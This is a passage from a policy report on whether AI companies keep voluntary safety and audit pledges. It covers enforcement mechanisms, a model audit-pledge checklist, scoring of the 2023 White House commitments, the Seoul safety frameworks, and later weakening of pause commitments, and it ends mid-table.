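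2. Does the pledge survive when it becomes costly? If talk binds, a company should accept some real cost to keep its word, such as delaying a release until the auditors finish. Skeptics expect it to reword or drop the pledge instead, and some developers have already weakened their safety frameworks.

3. Does the promised access arrive? This is the easiest question to check, since a good audit report answers it. Creeping commitment also predicts that access will widen from one audit to the next.

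4. Does the pledge bring law nearer or delay it? Legislators may decide that they no longer need to act. On the other hand, a company that already pays for audits may want a law that makes its competitors pay too. Some of the Equator banks wanted all banks, including those in large emerging economies, to apply the same rules, because borrowers could otherwise go to a bank with looser ones.

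## The view that pledges work only with dates, disclosure and penalties

A third view is that early pledges can work, but only if outsiders can tell when a company has broken one and the company suffers for breaking it. In the model of careful and careless companies, the careless company was willing to pledge when a proper audit was unlikely or when breaking the promise would do it little harm. Better drafting can change both conditions. If a company promises a kind of audit that is already feasible, by a fixed date, it can't rely on the audit remaining impossible. If it would also lose money or sales by missing the date, it has a reason to go through with the audit.

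### Knowing when a company has broken its word

Outsiders have struggled to tell whether companies kept the 2023 White House commitments, partly because the wording was loose. Wang, Huang and colleagues had to turn the text into 30 yes-or-no questions before they could score 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). Two researchers answered the questions separately for every company and agreed on only 363 of the 480 answers. The team blames much of the disagreement on ambiguity. For example, the commitment to "protecting children" might mean stopping a model from generating abusive images or monitoring how young children use chatbots.

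Wang and colleagues recommend that a commitment state its specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They also want commitments to fit each company's business. In 2023, companies that mostly didn't develop models signed the same promise to protect model weights as companies that did. Finally, the public should be able to verify what companies did. Each company could publish a report six months after signing on what it had done about each commitment. This would help show whether the company had changed its plans, which would be useful evidence on the selection effect, although companies have a reason to credit the pledge with work they were going to do anyway.

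Small hedges matter too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' published safety policies, gave one developer only 25% for its promise to share test results, partly because the developer wrote that it would "plan to continue" sharing them.

### Who could make a broken pledge expensive

Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues (2021), in *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits*, name insurers, courts and government agencies as possible enforcers. An insurer could refuse to cover a system unless its developer had assessed the risks beforehand and kept continuous logs. Courts could come to see an independent audit as part of the care they expect from a developer, so a company that skipped one would be in a weak position after an accident. Regulators could fine a company or shut it down. Falco and colleagues would rather start with incentives such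 as tax breaks while regulators are still learning about the risks.

They were writing mainly about systems such as self-driving cars and medical devices, where an accident usually has an identifiable victim. It might be much harder to trace a frontier model's contribution to a cyberattack, which would make all three enforcers less effective.

Insurance has attracted particular interest because an insurer that misjudges a developer has to pay the resulting claims. Weil expects insurers to monitor a developer throughout the policy and to make repairs a condition of coverage. They could also charge more when a developer's systems are hard to evaluate, so skipping a promised audit might raise the premium.

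Weil doesn't expect premiums to reflect the risk of an extreme catastrophe. If the damage would bankrupt the insurer many times over, the insurer has little more at stake than a paid auditor. Developers also have little reason to buy cover for damages they could never pay themselves, so Weil wants the law to require it. Even ordinary coverage was unsettled in January 2026, when Brundage and colleagues reported that some insurers had begun to exclude AI-related harms from their policies while others were selling specialized cover. They asked governments to rule quickly on proposed exclusions.

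Government purchasing may be a quicker route. Brundage and colleagues propose that agencies require an audit, at a stated assurance level, before they buy AI services for fields such as health and defense. A company that let its audits lapse would lose those sales. But this requirement would give agencies no influence over developers that don't sell to governments, and customers in general have little influence over a company such as Safe Superintelligence, which doesn't prioritize selling products.

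Brundage and colleagues therefore see a legal mandate as a backup in case market pressure is too weak. A mandate would still need something for auditors to check, but existing laws mostly require only that a company have some safety policy. Brundage and colleagues also warn against giving a company broad protection from lawsuits in return for a shallow audit.

### Pledges as clubs

*Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013) offers a theory of why enforcement matters in voluntary environmental programs. It describes these programs as clubs whose members share a good reputation that nonmembers can't use. Members are supposed to earn it mainly by following the club's rules, for example by cutting pollution, but some companies will join for the reputation and skip the work. If enough do, the club's name loses its value for everyone, including members that followed the rules.

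Potoski and Prakash list external audits, disclosure and sanctions as ways to stop members of voluntary programs from shirking. One sanction is expulsion, after which a member can no longer use the program's name. *The Institutional Design of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, a comparison of more than 400 programs, found that some had far more effective rules than others and that weak monitoring and enforcement let companies shirk. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash studied about 3,700 US facilities and found that joining ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, improved compliance with government regulations. Certification requires an outside audit, but the study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the audits.

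An AI company that pledges alone has no fellow club members who would expose it to protect their own reputations. Only outsiders can punish it, and they may not. Potoski and Prakash also warn that investors and customers may punish a company for staying out of a program without rewarding it for joining. The company then mainly needs to be listed as a member, which a symbolic pledge can achieve as well as a serious one.

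### Nine things an audit pledge should settle

The proposals above, along with what auditors need in order to do their work, suggest a checklist for an audit pledge.

| Element | What the pledge should specify | Can a company settle it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Which models, including those that only staff use | Yes |
| Auditor and independence | Who may do the audit, who pays, and which financial ties rule an auditor out | Independence rules, yes; the auditor's name may take longer |
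| Access | Which models, records and staff the auditor can examine | A minimum, yes; the deepest access, no |
| Criteria | What the auditor will compare the company's conduct with | The company's own policies, yes; industry-wide criteria, no |
| Date or trigger | When the audit is due, and which events require another | Yes |
| Adverse findings | What the company will publish if the result is bad | Yes |
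| Progress reports | When the company will account for its preparations | Yes |
| Consequence of a lapse | What the company loses if it breaks the pledge | Yes |
| Rules for changes | Who must agree to a change, and how much notice the public gets | Yes |

Immature audit methods are therefore a poor excuse for leaving out most of these terms. Deadlines, publication rules and the list of systems covered don't depend on how an auditor tests a model, although the list needs careful wording. The July 2023 White House commitments applied only to models more powerful overall than the current industry frontier, so a company could have repeatedly released models just behind the leaders without the commitments covering any of them. The version for the next group of signatories instead compared each new model with the company's own best model.

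Finding an auditor may take longer. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) compares six kinds of firm that could check whether a developer follows its safety framework, its published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. The paper rates the largest accounting firms highly on compliance reviews but poorly on AI expertise, and evaluation firms such as METR the other way round. The two could work together, but a company might need months to assemble such a team. In the meantime, it can promise that the lead auditor will own none of its shares and that the fee won't depend on the findings.

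Promising auditors unlimited access would be reckless. Homewood and colleagues cite an Amazon Web Services insider who noticed a misconfiguration during a security compliance review and later exploited it to reach Capital One's banking data. A company can offer records and interviews now, then widen access as secure methods improve. It can also accept that auditors will draw unfavorable conclusions if it refuses a request without good reason, as auditors in other fields do.

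Audit criteria are the hardest to settle early. A company can already ask auditors for what Homewood and colleagues call a compliance review, which checks whether it follows its own safety framework. But judging whether the framework is good enough to control the risks takes an adequacy review, which needs standards from outside the company.

Even a compliance review can show little if the framework is vague. Anthropic wrote in its framework that it "may also solicit external expert input" before certain final decisions. An auditor could never find the company in breach of that sentence, because it doesn't require anything. Homewood and colleagues suggest that companies replace such optional wording with conditions that would trigger a consultation.

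### A vague pledge, rewritten

Imagine that a company publishes this pledge:

> We plan to work with independent experts to audit our most advanced models as best practices mature.

It would be almost impossible to show that the company had broken this promise, because it only plans to do the work and best practices can keep maturing forever. The version below covers all nine elements. Its terms are illustrative, and another company might reasonably choose different numbers.

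| Element | Rewritten clause |
|---|---|
| Systems covered | "The first audit will cover our most capable released model. The second will cover our three most capable models, including any that only our staff use." |
| Auditor and independence | "Within six months we will name a lead auditor who owns none of our shares and does no other paid work for us. We will fix the fee in advance." |
| Access | "The first audit will meet at least AAL-1 and the second at least AAL-2. In the second, the auditor will choose which staff to interview." |
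| Criteria | "The auditor will check whether we follow today's version of our safety framework, or a later version if it is stricter. Once an independent body publishes criteria for frontier AI audits, the next audit will use those as well." |
| Date or trigger | "We will publish the results of the first audit within 12 months and the second within 24. If anyone steals our model weights, we will commission an extra audit within 90 days." |
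| Adverse findings | "We will publish a summary of every audit, including unfavorable findings, any access we refused, and what we will repair by when. The auditor will state publicly whether the summary is fair." |
| Progress reports | "Every six months we will report what we have done under each clause and which steps we had already planned before we signed." |
| Consequence of a lapse | "If we miss a deadline, we will release no new model until we meet it. We have also placed $50 million with an independent trustee, who will donate it to universities for training auditors if we are more than 90 days late." |
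| Rules for changes | "We will announce any change 90 days ahead. A change that weakens this pledge needs the approval of an outside panel whose members we cannot dismiss." |

Since the first audit needs only AAL-1, the company can't delay it by saying the methods aren't ready. The deposit is far larger than the likely fee for either audit. A company with terrible practices might still rather lose the deposit than publish what the auditors found.

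| Time since signing | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|
| 6 months | Is the progress report online? Does the named auditor confirm the appointment? Does the trustee confirm that it holds the money? |
| 12 months | Has the company published the audit summary, with its assurance level and any refused requests? Does the auditor call it fair? If it is late, has the company released a new model anyway? |
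| 24 months | Did the second audit reach AAL-2 and include models that only staff use? Did the company make the repairs it announced a year earlier? Does the pledge still match an archived copy of the original? |

A reporter could do most of this with a web browser and a few phone calls. Progress reports of roughly this kind already exist. Wang and colleagues praise an Anthropic web page that lists the company's voluntary commitments beside the actions it has taken, but they note that the page gives only the company's own view of how the two match.

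Some failures would stay hidden. Even the AAL-2 auditors might never learn of an internal model that the company left off the list. They would also need budgets or plans from before the signing to check which steps the company "had already planned".

### Whether anyone would sign

Terms like these could put companies off. Club theory predicts that stricter rules will attract fewer members, and even large rewards may not offset this effect. In *Government Clubs*, Coglianese and Nash found that the US Environmental Protection Agency's voluntary programs with the greatest regulatory benefits tended to have the fewest members. They attribute this to how the agency designed the programs.

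There is also a case for starting with loose pledges. Green (2015) argues in *The strength of weakness* that climate groups that are easy to join and impose minimal sanctions can attract many members and solve technical problems in measuring greenhouse gases. A loose audit pledge might similarly help developers agree on how to record release decisions, even if it couldn't make any of them submit to a demanding audit.

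Pledges with strict terms may attract only companies that would meet them anyway. As Potoski and Prakash point out, joining a program doesn't improve the performance of companies that were already doing what it requires. A demanding pledge could then be very good at identifying careful companies but change very little about how any company behaves.

One reply is that a frontier AI pledge doesn't need many signatories. ISO 14001 had 250,000 participating facilities by 2010, but only a few companies build frontier models, so a serious audit at even one would cover a meaningful part of the industry. This is only partly reassuring, because the company that refuses to sign may have the worst security.

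Another answer is to offer several levels of commitment, as the green building program LEED does with its Certified, Silver, Gold and Platinum ratings. The AAL scale could work the same way. Homewood and colleagues also suggest three tiers for compliance reviews, but the "minimalist" tier requires very little. An accounting firm would look at sources such as public documents and organization charts, and the company would announce that a review had taken place but would not delay its plans if the reviewer found a problem. A low entry level is much easier to defend if the pledge also sets a date for moving up, as the rewritten pledge does.

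### Terms that a company can rewrite

Skeptics can object that a company is free to change terms it wrote for itself, including the rules for changing them. Potoski and Prakash describe a similar danger in environmental programs. Because reputations change slowly, a sponsor may earn a reputation for strict standards and then quietly weaken the standards.

They suggest several defenses. A program can give outsiders a say over its rules. The Sustainable Forestry Initiative, which the US forest industry sponsors, does this through a review board of 18 independent experts. A program can also require large majorities for changes. The International Organization for Standardization, which publishes ISO 14001, needs the approval of two-thirds of the members that worked on a standard and three-fourths of all voting members. Finally, a program can ask an outside organization to certify it.

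Companies worry that a pledge's sponsor will tighten the rules once leaving has become difficult. Clear rules on how the pledge can change could therefore make them more willing to sign, which partly answers the objection that demanding terms deter signatories.

A company that pledges alone has no other members to outvote it, so it has to give an outsider a right that it can't revoke. Besides the trustee's deposit, it could sign contracts that let customers cancel if an audit is late. The rest of the rewritten pledge is weaker, because the company could ignore its outside panel, drop its promise to hold back new models and release one, and its only certain loss would be the $50 million. Delaying a major release could easily cost a frontier developer more than that, so the promise to wait probably needs a stronger enforcer, such as a very large customer or a government.

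## Did companies keep the 2023 White House commitments?

The 2023 White House commitments had no deadlines or penalties, and nobody was assigned to check them. They are still one of the best tests of whether AI companies do what they promise, because 16 companies signed almost the same text and Wang and colleagues scored all of them against it. The average score was 53%, but the scoring rules make it hard to say whether that means the companies kept about half their promises.

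### What the companies signed

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the commitments on July 21, 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September. Apple signed in July 2024, after launching Apple Intelligence. Each company made eight commitments, listed here with the average score Wang and colleagues gave each one.

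| Commitment | What each company promised | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Have staff and outside experts try to make models fail in dangerous ways | 35% |
| Information sharing | Exchange information about risks with other companies and governments | 53% |
| Model-weight security | Protect unreleased weights from outsiders and from the company's own staff | 17% |
| Third-party reporting | Reward outsiders who find and report flaws | 34% |
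| Marking AI content | Help people recognize AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | Publish each major model's abilities, limits and safety test results | 64% |
| Research on social risks | Support safety research, privacy and child protection | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | Support AI work on problems such as cancer and climate change, and teach people about AI | 35% |

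None of these commitments is a promise to be audited. "Third-party reporting" means bug bounties, contests and prizes. A researcher who claims a bounty has found a flaw in the product, usually without seeing the company's records, and has no say over whether the company fixes it. External red-teaming is closer to an audit, but it also tests models rather than the company's conduct.

The July text, which OpenAI posted in full, covered only models beyond the industry frontier, which most of the September signatories were unlikely to build soon. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, was stricter for them because it used each company's own best model as the benchmark. But it loosened the July promise to red-team for a list of dangers that included biological weapons and self-replication, requiring this only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case".

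Neither text explains how the results of red-teaming should affect the decision to release a model. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O'Brien pointed out this large gap soon after the July signing. A company could discover a serious danger, release the model anyway and still have kept its promise to red-team.

### From a promise to a score

Wang and colleagues based each of their 30 yes-or-no questions, or indicators, on an excerpt from the commitments. They accepted only evidence that the companies had published by December 31, 2024, and excluded leaks, news reports and outside analysis. They started with technical reports, blog posts and safety policies, then used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to look for more evidence on every indicator for each company. For indicators about a particular model, they scored the company's flagship, such as OpenAI's o1 or Meta's Llama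 3.3.

The companies had promised, for example, a "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed red-teaming regime" that drew on independent experts and covered all major releases within scope. To earn the point for external red-teaming, a company had to describe a structured exercise devoted to it and explain what the outside team did; a bug bounty didn't count.

| Company | What the researchers found | Score |
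|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A network of outside experts who help to assess risks | 1 |
| Anthropic | Red-teaming with outside biosecurity experts, and participation in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge | 1 |
| Cohere | Participation in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge | 1 |
| Salesforce | Two external red-teaming exercises, with too little detail to judge them | 0 |
| IBM | An outside company that red-teamed its Granite models, with no account of how | 0 |
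| Amazon | Nothing relevant | 0 |

Eight of the 16 companies earned this point: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI. The last four earned it only by taking part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge in 2023. Giving them the point for one event is generous, since the promise covered all major releases. Without those four, only a quarter of the companies would have passed.

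Salesforce's score of zero looks harsh by comparison. The published evidence doesn't show whether the company's two exercises were better or worse than the challenge Cohere joined.

### The scores

OpenAI scored highest with 83% (25 of 30 points), followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, although it had signed only about five months before the cut-off. The average was 53.3%. The abstract of the proceedings version by Wang and colleagues gives 54%, but its results section gives 53.3%.

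Model-weight security had the lowest average, at 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned any points. The full table of results gives a higher average, 23%, with ten zeros. The difference comes from Palantir, which gets all three security points in that table because, as far as the researchers knew, it didn't develop frontier models.

Companies got many other points by default. Half of them built no flagship model that produced audio or images, so they automatically passed all four indicators on marking AI content. The average score for that commitment was 92% mainly for this reason. Of the 256 points companies earned in the full table, 36 were for indicators that didn't apply to them. Excluding those indicators, companies earned 220 of 444 possible points, or just under 50%.

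The 34% average for third-party reporting is probably too low. Companies could keep this commitment either by setting up bounties, contests or prizes for AI flaws, or by adding their AI systems to an existing bug bounty program. Wang and colleagues scored these options as two separate indicators, so Google got only half marks for expanding its existing program. If either option is enough, eight of the 16 companies kept the commitment and the average rises to 50%.

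The rubric was also strict about helping citizens understand AI, and no company earned that point. Microsoft and OpenAI had launched a $2 million fund for AI education among voters and vulnerable communities, but OpenAI still scored zero on this item because the fund's description mentioned AI's capabilities but not its nature, limitations and impact.

Some of these choices raise the scores and others lower them, so the true average could be somewhat higher or lower than 53%. They matter more when comparing companies with similar scores. OpenAI scored only one point higher than Anthropic, and the two initial scorers had disagreed on about a quarter of all scores.

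### Why the early signatories did better

The companies that signed first scored much higher.

| Signed | Companies | Points earned | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 7 | 145 of 210 | 69% |
| September 2023 | 8 | 107 of 240 | 45% |
| July 2024 | 1 (Apple) | 4 of 30 | 13% |

Default points don't explain the gap between the July and September signatories. Most of those points went to September signatories, and without them the averages are 68% for July and 38% for September.

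The July signatories' lead of 24 percentage points over the later signatories doesn't measure the effect of signing, because both groups signed. The July signatories also had only about two more months to act (roughly 17 instead of 15), which seems far too little to explain the lead.

A selection effect is a better explanation. The White House started with leading developers, which probably already had more safety staff and published longer technical reports than a company such as Adobe. *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, a report on the July signing, said the companies might already be following most of the guidelines. Wang and colleagues also suspect that the July signatories' business practices fit the commitments better.

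Inflection signed in July alongside Google and OpenAI but scored only 37%, below the average for September signatories. The other six July signatories averaged 74%, and all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier developers. Inflection is only one company, but its score suggests that the type of company mattered more than the signing date.

Joining the forum also earned each member two points for sharing information about risks. Dropping both indicators for every company narrows the gap between the July and September signatories only from 24 percentage points to 22.

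The Frontier Model Forum shows how hard it is to tell what the pledge caused. In July 2023, the companies promised to establish or join a forum for sharing safety standards. Five days later, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, which Ee and O'Brien thought lent weight to the commitments. The companies can hardly have planned an industry association in five days. They might have created it because of their talks with the White House, or added something they were already planning to the pledge.

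In some cases, companies clearly did the work they were credited for before they made the commitments. Wang and colleagues had their AI search look for company actions since the beginning of 2023, more than six months before the first companies signed, and some of the evidence is even older. Salesforce earned its point for protecting children through its role in a task force, based on a source from 2019. Meta earned both of its points for helping with society's greatest challenges through a climate partnership and a deep learning course that it had described in 2022. The pledge can't have caused the companies to start this work, though it may have encouraged them to continue it.

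The July signatories scored 69%, but the study does not show how much the pledge added, because it has no earlier scores or unsigned companies for comparison. The pledge added three points if the signatories would have reached 66% without it, and 29 points if they would have reached only 40%.

Researchers could still collect some of this evidence. Wang and colleagues published their criteria and search scripts, so another team could use them to score the July signatories on what they had published by mid-2023 and compare them with developers that never signed, such as Mistral. The comparison would be imperfect because companies that sign pledges may also be more eager to publicize their safety work.

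For the first anniversary of the July 2023 signing, MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. According to the Benton Institute's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024), the companies were doing more red-teaming and watermarking, but it was unclear what the commitments had changed.

### What a zero means

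A company gets a zero if the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Good conduct can therefore score badly, because the companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments. A company with excellent security, for example, might keep the details private so that thieves can't use them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that at least one company published something on each security indicator.

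OpenAI, for example, scored zero for detecting insider threats. The source listed beside that score is a 2024 article called *OpenAI is Hiring Someone to Investigate its Own Employees*. The title suggests that OpenAI was at least hiring for such work, but the study's rules did not award points based on news articles.

Meta's zero for weight security is also odd because the commitment covers only unreleased weights, and the researchers scored Meta on Llama 3.3, whose weights anyone can download. Meta had to protect those weights only until it released them. The score is little evidence of whether it did, or of how well it protects its unreleased models.

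### What a point means

Companies received points for publishing suitable descriptions of what they do, but nobody checked whether the descriptions were true. Anthropic earned its insider-threat point because its safety framework indicated that it had an insider risk program. The program may be very good, but a minimal one described in the same sentence would have earned the same point.

Wang and colleagues sometimes gave credit even when they knew of conflicting conduct. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organizations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation there. The researchers wanted a consistent baseline, so they gave credit for any constructive step that met their minimum standard.

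They also had to judge how specific a description was. Google got the point for restricting access to model weights after saying, in general terms, that only staff with a business need had access. Cohere made a similar statement about its cloud infrastructure and sensitive tools but got a zero because it didn't mention weights. These two statements don't establish that Google guards its weights more carefully, though it may.

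Still, this scoring is stricter than the companies' own accounts. Meta said it had kept its information-sharing commitment by publicly releasing material about its models' capabilities and limitations. Wang and colleagues counted that as public reporting and required information sharing to go beyond what was already public. Meta earned its two points for sharing information about risks through the Frontier Model Forum. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government, which they did through testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

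### Where the study can detect a broken promise

The study is most informative about public reporting because the companies had promised to publish reports. If a company never releases one, outsiders can see that it hasn't changed its practice as promised.

The commitment called for reports on major new models within scope that included safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing. Only five of the 16 companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) earned the point for safety evaluations. Five companies earned the point for adversarial testing, but only Anthropic and OpenAI earned both points.

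Some of the zeros for safety evaluations are debatable. IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia had published evaluations, but these didn't cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Under the commitment, companies had to include dangerous capabilities only as far as they could responsibly disclose them, so these three could argue that they had done enough.

For six others, the researchers found no relevant evaluations. Palantir may have had no model to report on. Inflection could argue that its model wasn't ahead of the industry frontier, so the July text didn't require a report. Adobe and Stability AI have less of an excuse, because they built models and signed the September text. They probably broke this part of the commitment, unless they published evaluations that the researchers missed. That is possible because companies sometimes put such documents where they are hard to find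 on their websites.

Bug bounties are also fairly easy to judge from outside, since a company that wants strangers to report flaws has good reason to advertise the reward. The eight zeros for third-party reporting are therefore probably better evidence of inaction than the zeros for security. Outsiders could still miss a private program, though. Cohere said it ran an invitation-only bounty but published too little for the researchers to give it credit.

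Internal red-teaming and weight security are much harder to judge. A company could score high because it complied or because it wrote a good document, and it could score low because it neglected the work or kept it secret. To find out which, an outsider would have to read the red team's reports and check who had opened the weight files. The 2023 commitments gave no outsider the right to do that.

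## What happened when safety pledges became costly?

Unlike the White House commitments, some pledges came with a date, a number or an obvious price, which makes them easier to judge.

### A safety framework by February 2025

On May 21, 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to a set of promises, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, which opened in France on February 10, 2025. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, with examples, and describe what the company would do if a model reached them. The companies also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards could keep the risk below the thresholds.

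Companies could change their approach later, but they had to do so publicly and give their reasons.

Four more companies joined after the summit, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The dates in the table below come from METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list compiled soon after the deadline, and its December 2025 update. Most of the remarks on content come from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria and sometimes looked at later versions.

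| Company | Framework published? | What the text covered |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Around the deadline | Names the executives who must hear about an exceeded threshold |
| Anthropic | Before the summit | Highest overall score, 34% |
| Cohere | Around the deadline | Lowest overall score, 8% |
| G42 | Around the deadline | Evaluation results go to a governance board at least every six months |
| Google | Around the deadline or earlier | Research plans, but no specific safeguards, for loss of control |
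| Meta | Around the deadline | Threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat |
| Microsoft | Around the deadline | Detailed account of who runs the framework |
| Naver | Around the deadline or earlier | Board or its risk committee makes the final decisions |
| OpenAI | Around the deadline or earlier | Leaders may accept the risk that remains after safeguards |
| xAI | Draft on the deadline, final version in August 2025 | Draft left its thresholds blank |
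| IBM | Partly | Summary of existing practices, with no framework for severe risks |
| Samsung | Partly | AI that runs on its devices |
| Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | Not by December 2025 | Nothing |
| Magic (joined later) | Around the deadline or earlier | Early-warning evaluations by an internal team |
| Nvidia (joined later) | After METR's first list | List of potential hazards, with staff who can intervene |
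| 01.AI, Minimax (joined later) | Not by December 2025 | Nothing |

Nine of the original 16 companies therefore had a full framework out at about the right time, and xAI had a draft.

They did worse on content. The Seoul text required thresholds whose breach people could assess, but all 12 frameworks scored below 25% on defining an acceptable level of risk in terms outsiders could verify. Companies mostly used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. The signatories had also promised to stop if safeguards fell short, but most frameworks use softer wording, such as saying the company "may consider" a pause.

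The median score was only 18%, but the criteria come from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and ask for more than the Seoul text did, so the score doesn't show what share of their promises companies kept. A company that copied the best practice of each of its peers would have scored 54%, so the companies could have written much stronger frameworks using existing practices. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, assessed the companies against the Seoul text itself and found that most of them, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not done everything they promised.

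The pledge didn't cause Anthropic to publish its safety framework, which dates from September 2023. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* expected new frameworks only from developers that didn't already have one. But Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025, just before a deadline they had agreed to. A selection effect can explain why careful companies write safety frameworks, but it less easily explains why several published them so close together and so near the deadline. This timing is probably the clearest sign in the AI record that a pledge made companies do something, although it only shows that they published a document.

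Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers, found that two signatories, Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai), still had no published framework in mid-2026, two years after they signed. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which never signed, had not published one either. An earlier edition, Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), had listed Zhipu's framework as published, but METR's list a month later did not include one.

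### xAI's blank thresholds

xAI (2025) dated its first draft February 10, the day of the deadline. The draft, which xAI reissued ten days later, applied only to "future models not currently in development". In place of most thresholds it had "X%", followed by an example. xAI planned to release an updated version within three months.

xAI missed that date too, as Wiggers (2025) reported in May in *xAI's promised safety report is MIA*. In July, it released its Grok 4 model without a safety report (Fortune, 2025). If Grok 4 was already in development in February, xAI could have replied that the draft didn't apply to it. xAI published the final framework on August 20, more than three months late.

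The draft's example thresholds would have been demanding. Four of them were lower than scores that existing models had already reached.

| Test | Example limit in the draft | Score the draft gave for existing models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical virology questions (VCT) | 15% | 35.4%, the best models in January 2025 |
| Hazardous biology knowledge (WMDP-Bio) | 65% | 82.2%, GPT-4 |
| Hazardous cybersecurity knowledge (WMDP-Cyber) | 50% | 55.3%, GPT-4 |
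| Professional hacking challenges (Cybench) | 30% | 35%, the leading model in 2024 |

Under the draft, safeguards were adequate only if Grok's scores stayed within the limits, with a possible exception if a release's benefits outweighed its risks. For a Grok model as capable as its competitors, xAI would therefore have had to either add safeguards strong enough to lower the model's scores or invoke the exception.

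xAI dropped all of these limits from its August framework. It still listed the tests but set only two thresholds for release. Its models had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry, and lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model stays honest under pressure. The second threshold matches the draft's example. xAI planned to add more thresholds.

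*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique from AI Lab Watch, called xAI's two thresholds nearly meaningless because a model could meet both and still be dangerous. It also noted that xAI hadn't said whether its model met the first.

xAI also weakened its wording. In February, it wrote that it "would immediately notify" law enforcement of an imminent and significantly harmful event. By August, it had changed this to say that it "may notify" them if it decides this is warranted.

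So xAI kept its promise to publish and, eventually, its promise to fill in the blanks, but the numbers it chose placed little burden on it. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index found no procedure linking a breached threshold to release decisions. Rules outside the pledge also influenced two newer versions. xAI wrote the December 2025 version to comply with a California law (xAI, 2025) and followed a European code of practice in the June 2026 version (xAI, 2026).

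### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the original version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safeguards weren't ready for them. Few pledges in the industry carried a greater commercial risk, since a company that pauses alone gives its competitors time to catch up or pull ahead.

Anthropic had left itself some room to weaken its safeguards before 2026. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes a provision under which Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a competitor lacked equivalent ones. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the total risk would then be small. If it lowered its safeguards, it would publicly acknowledge the overall danger from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to regulate.

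Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy took effect on February 24, 2026, and dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports instead. METR's *Published company policies* lists three more versions by the end of May 2026 and a fourth after that.

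In its long explanation of the change, Anthropic argued that if it stopped and nobody else did, equally powerful models would still be built, by companies that might take less care. It also argued that rigid commitments can distort a company's assessment of risk. If crossing a threshold automatically stops the company's main project, the people who decide whether a model has crossed it are under enormous pressure to say no. A company with more flexible rules might be more willing to admit that a model is dangerous.

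The second argument is good, and it applies to any pledge with an automatic penalty, including the strict audit pledge sketched earlier. But if a finding of danger no longer leads to a pause, staff can report it more freely, while the company can more easily carry on despite it.

Critics mainly answered the first argument. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". If every developer may relax its safeguards when others do, standards can fall without anyone taking responsibility, because each developer can point to the rest. This reasoning holds even though the institute isn't neutral about pauses. One of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence.

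Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge in 2023 and could have predicted that some of them would not stop, so it could have made the same argument about competition then. Anthropic may be right that a unilateral pause would do little good, but if so, the original promise was a poor guide to what it would do once a pause became a realistic prospect.

Anthropic met one term of the Seoul text by announcing the change to its policy and giving reasons. Outsiders can't tell whether the old policy would have forced a pause in 2026.

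### Exemptions for what competitors do

The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pause commitments too.

OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, let the company adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Outsiders can easily check only whether OpenAI made the announcement.

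Google DeepMind made several quieter changes to its framework. The table compares two versions, using quotations collected in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
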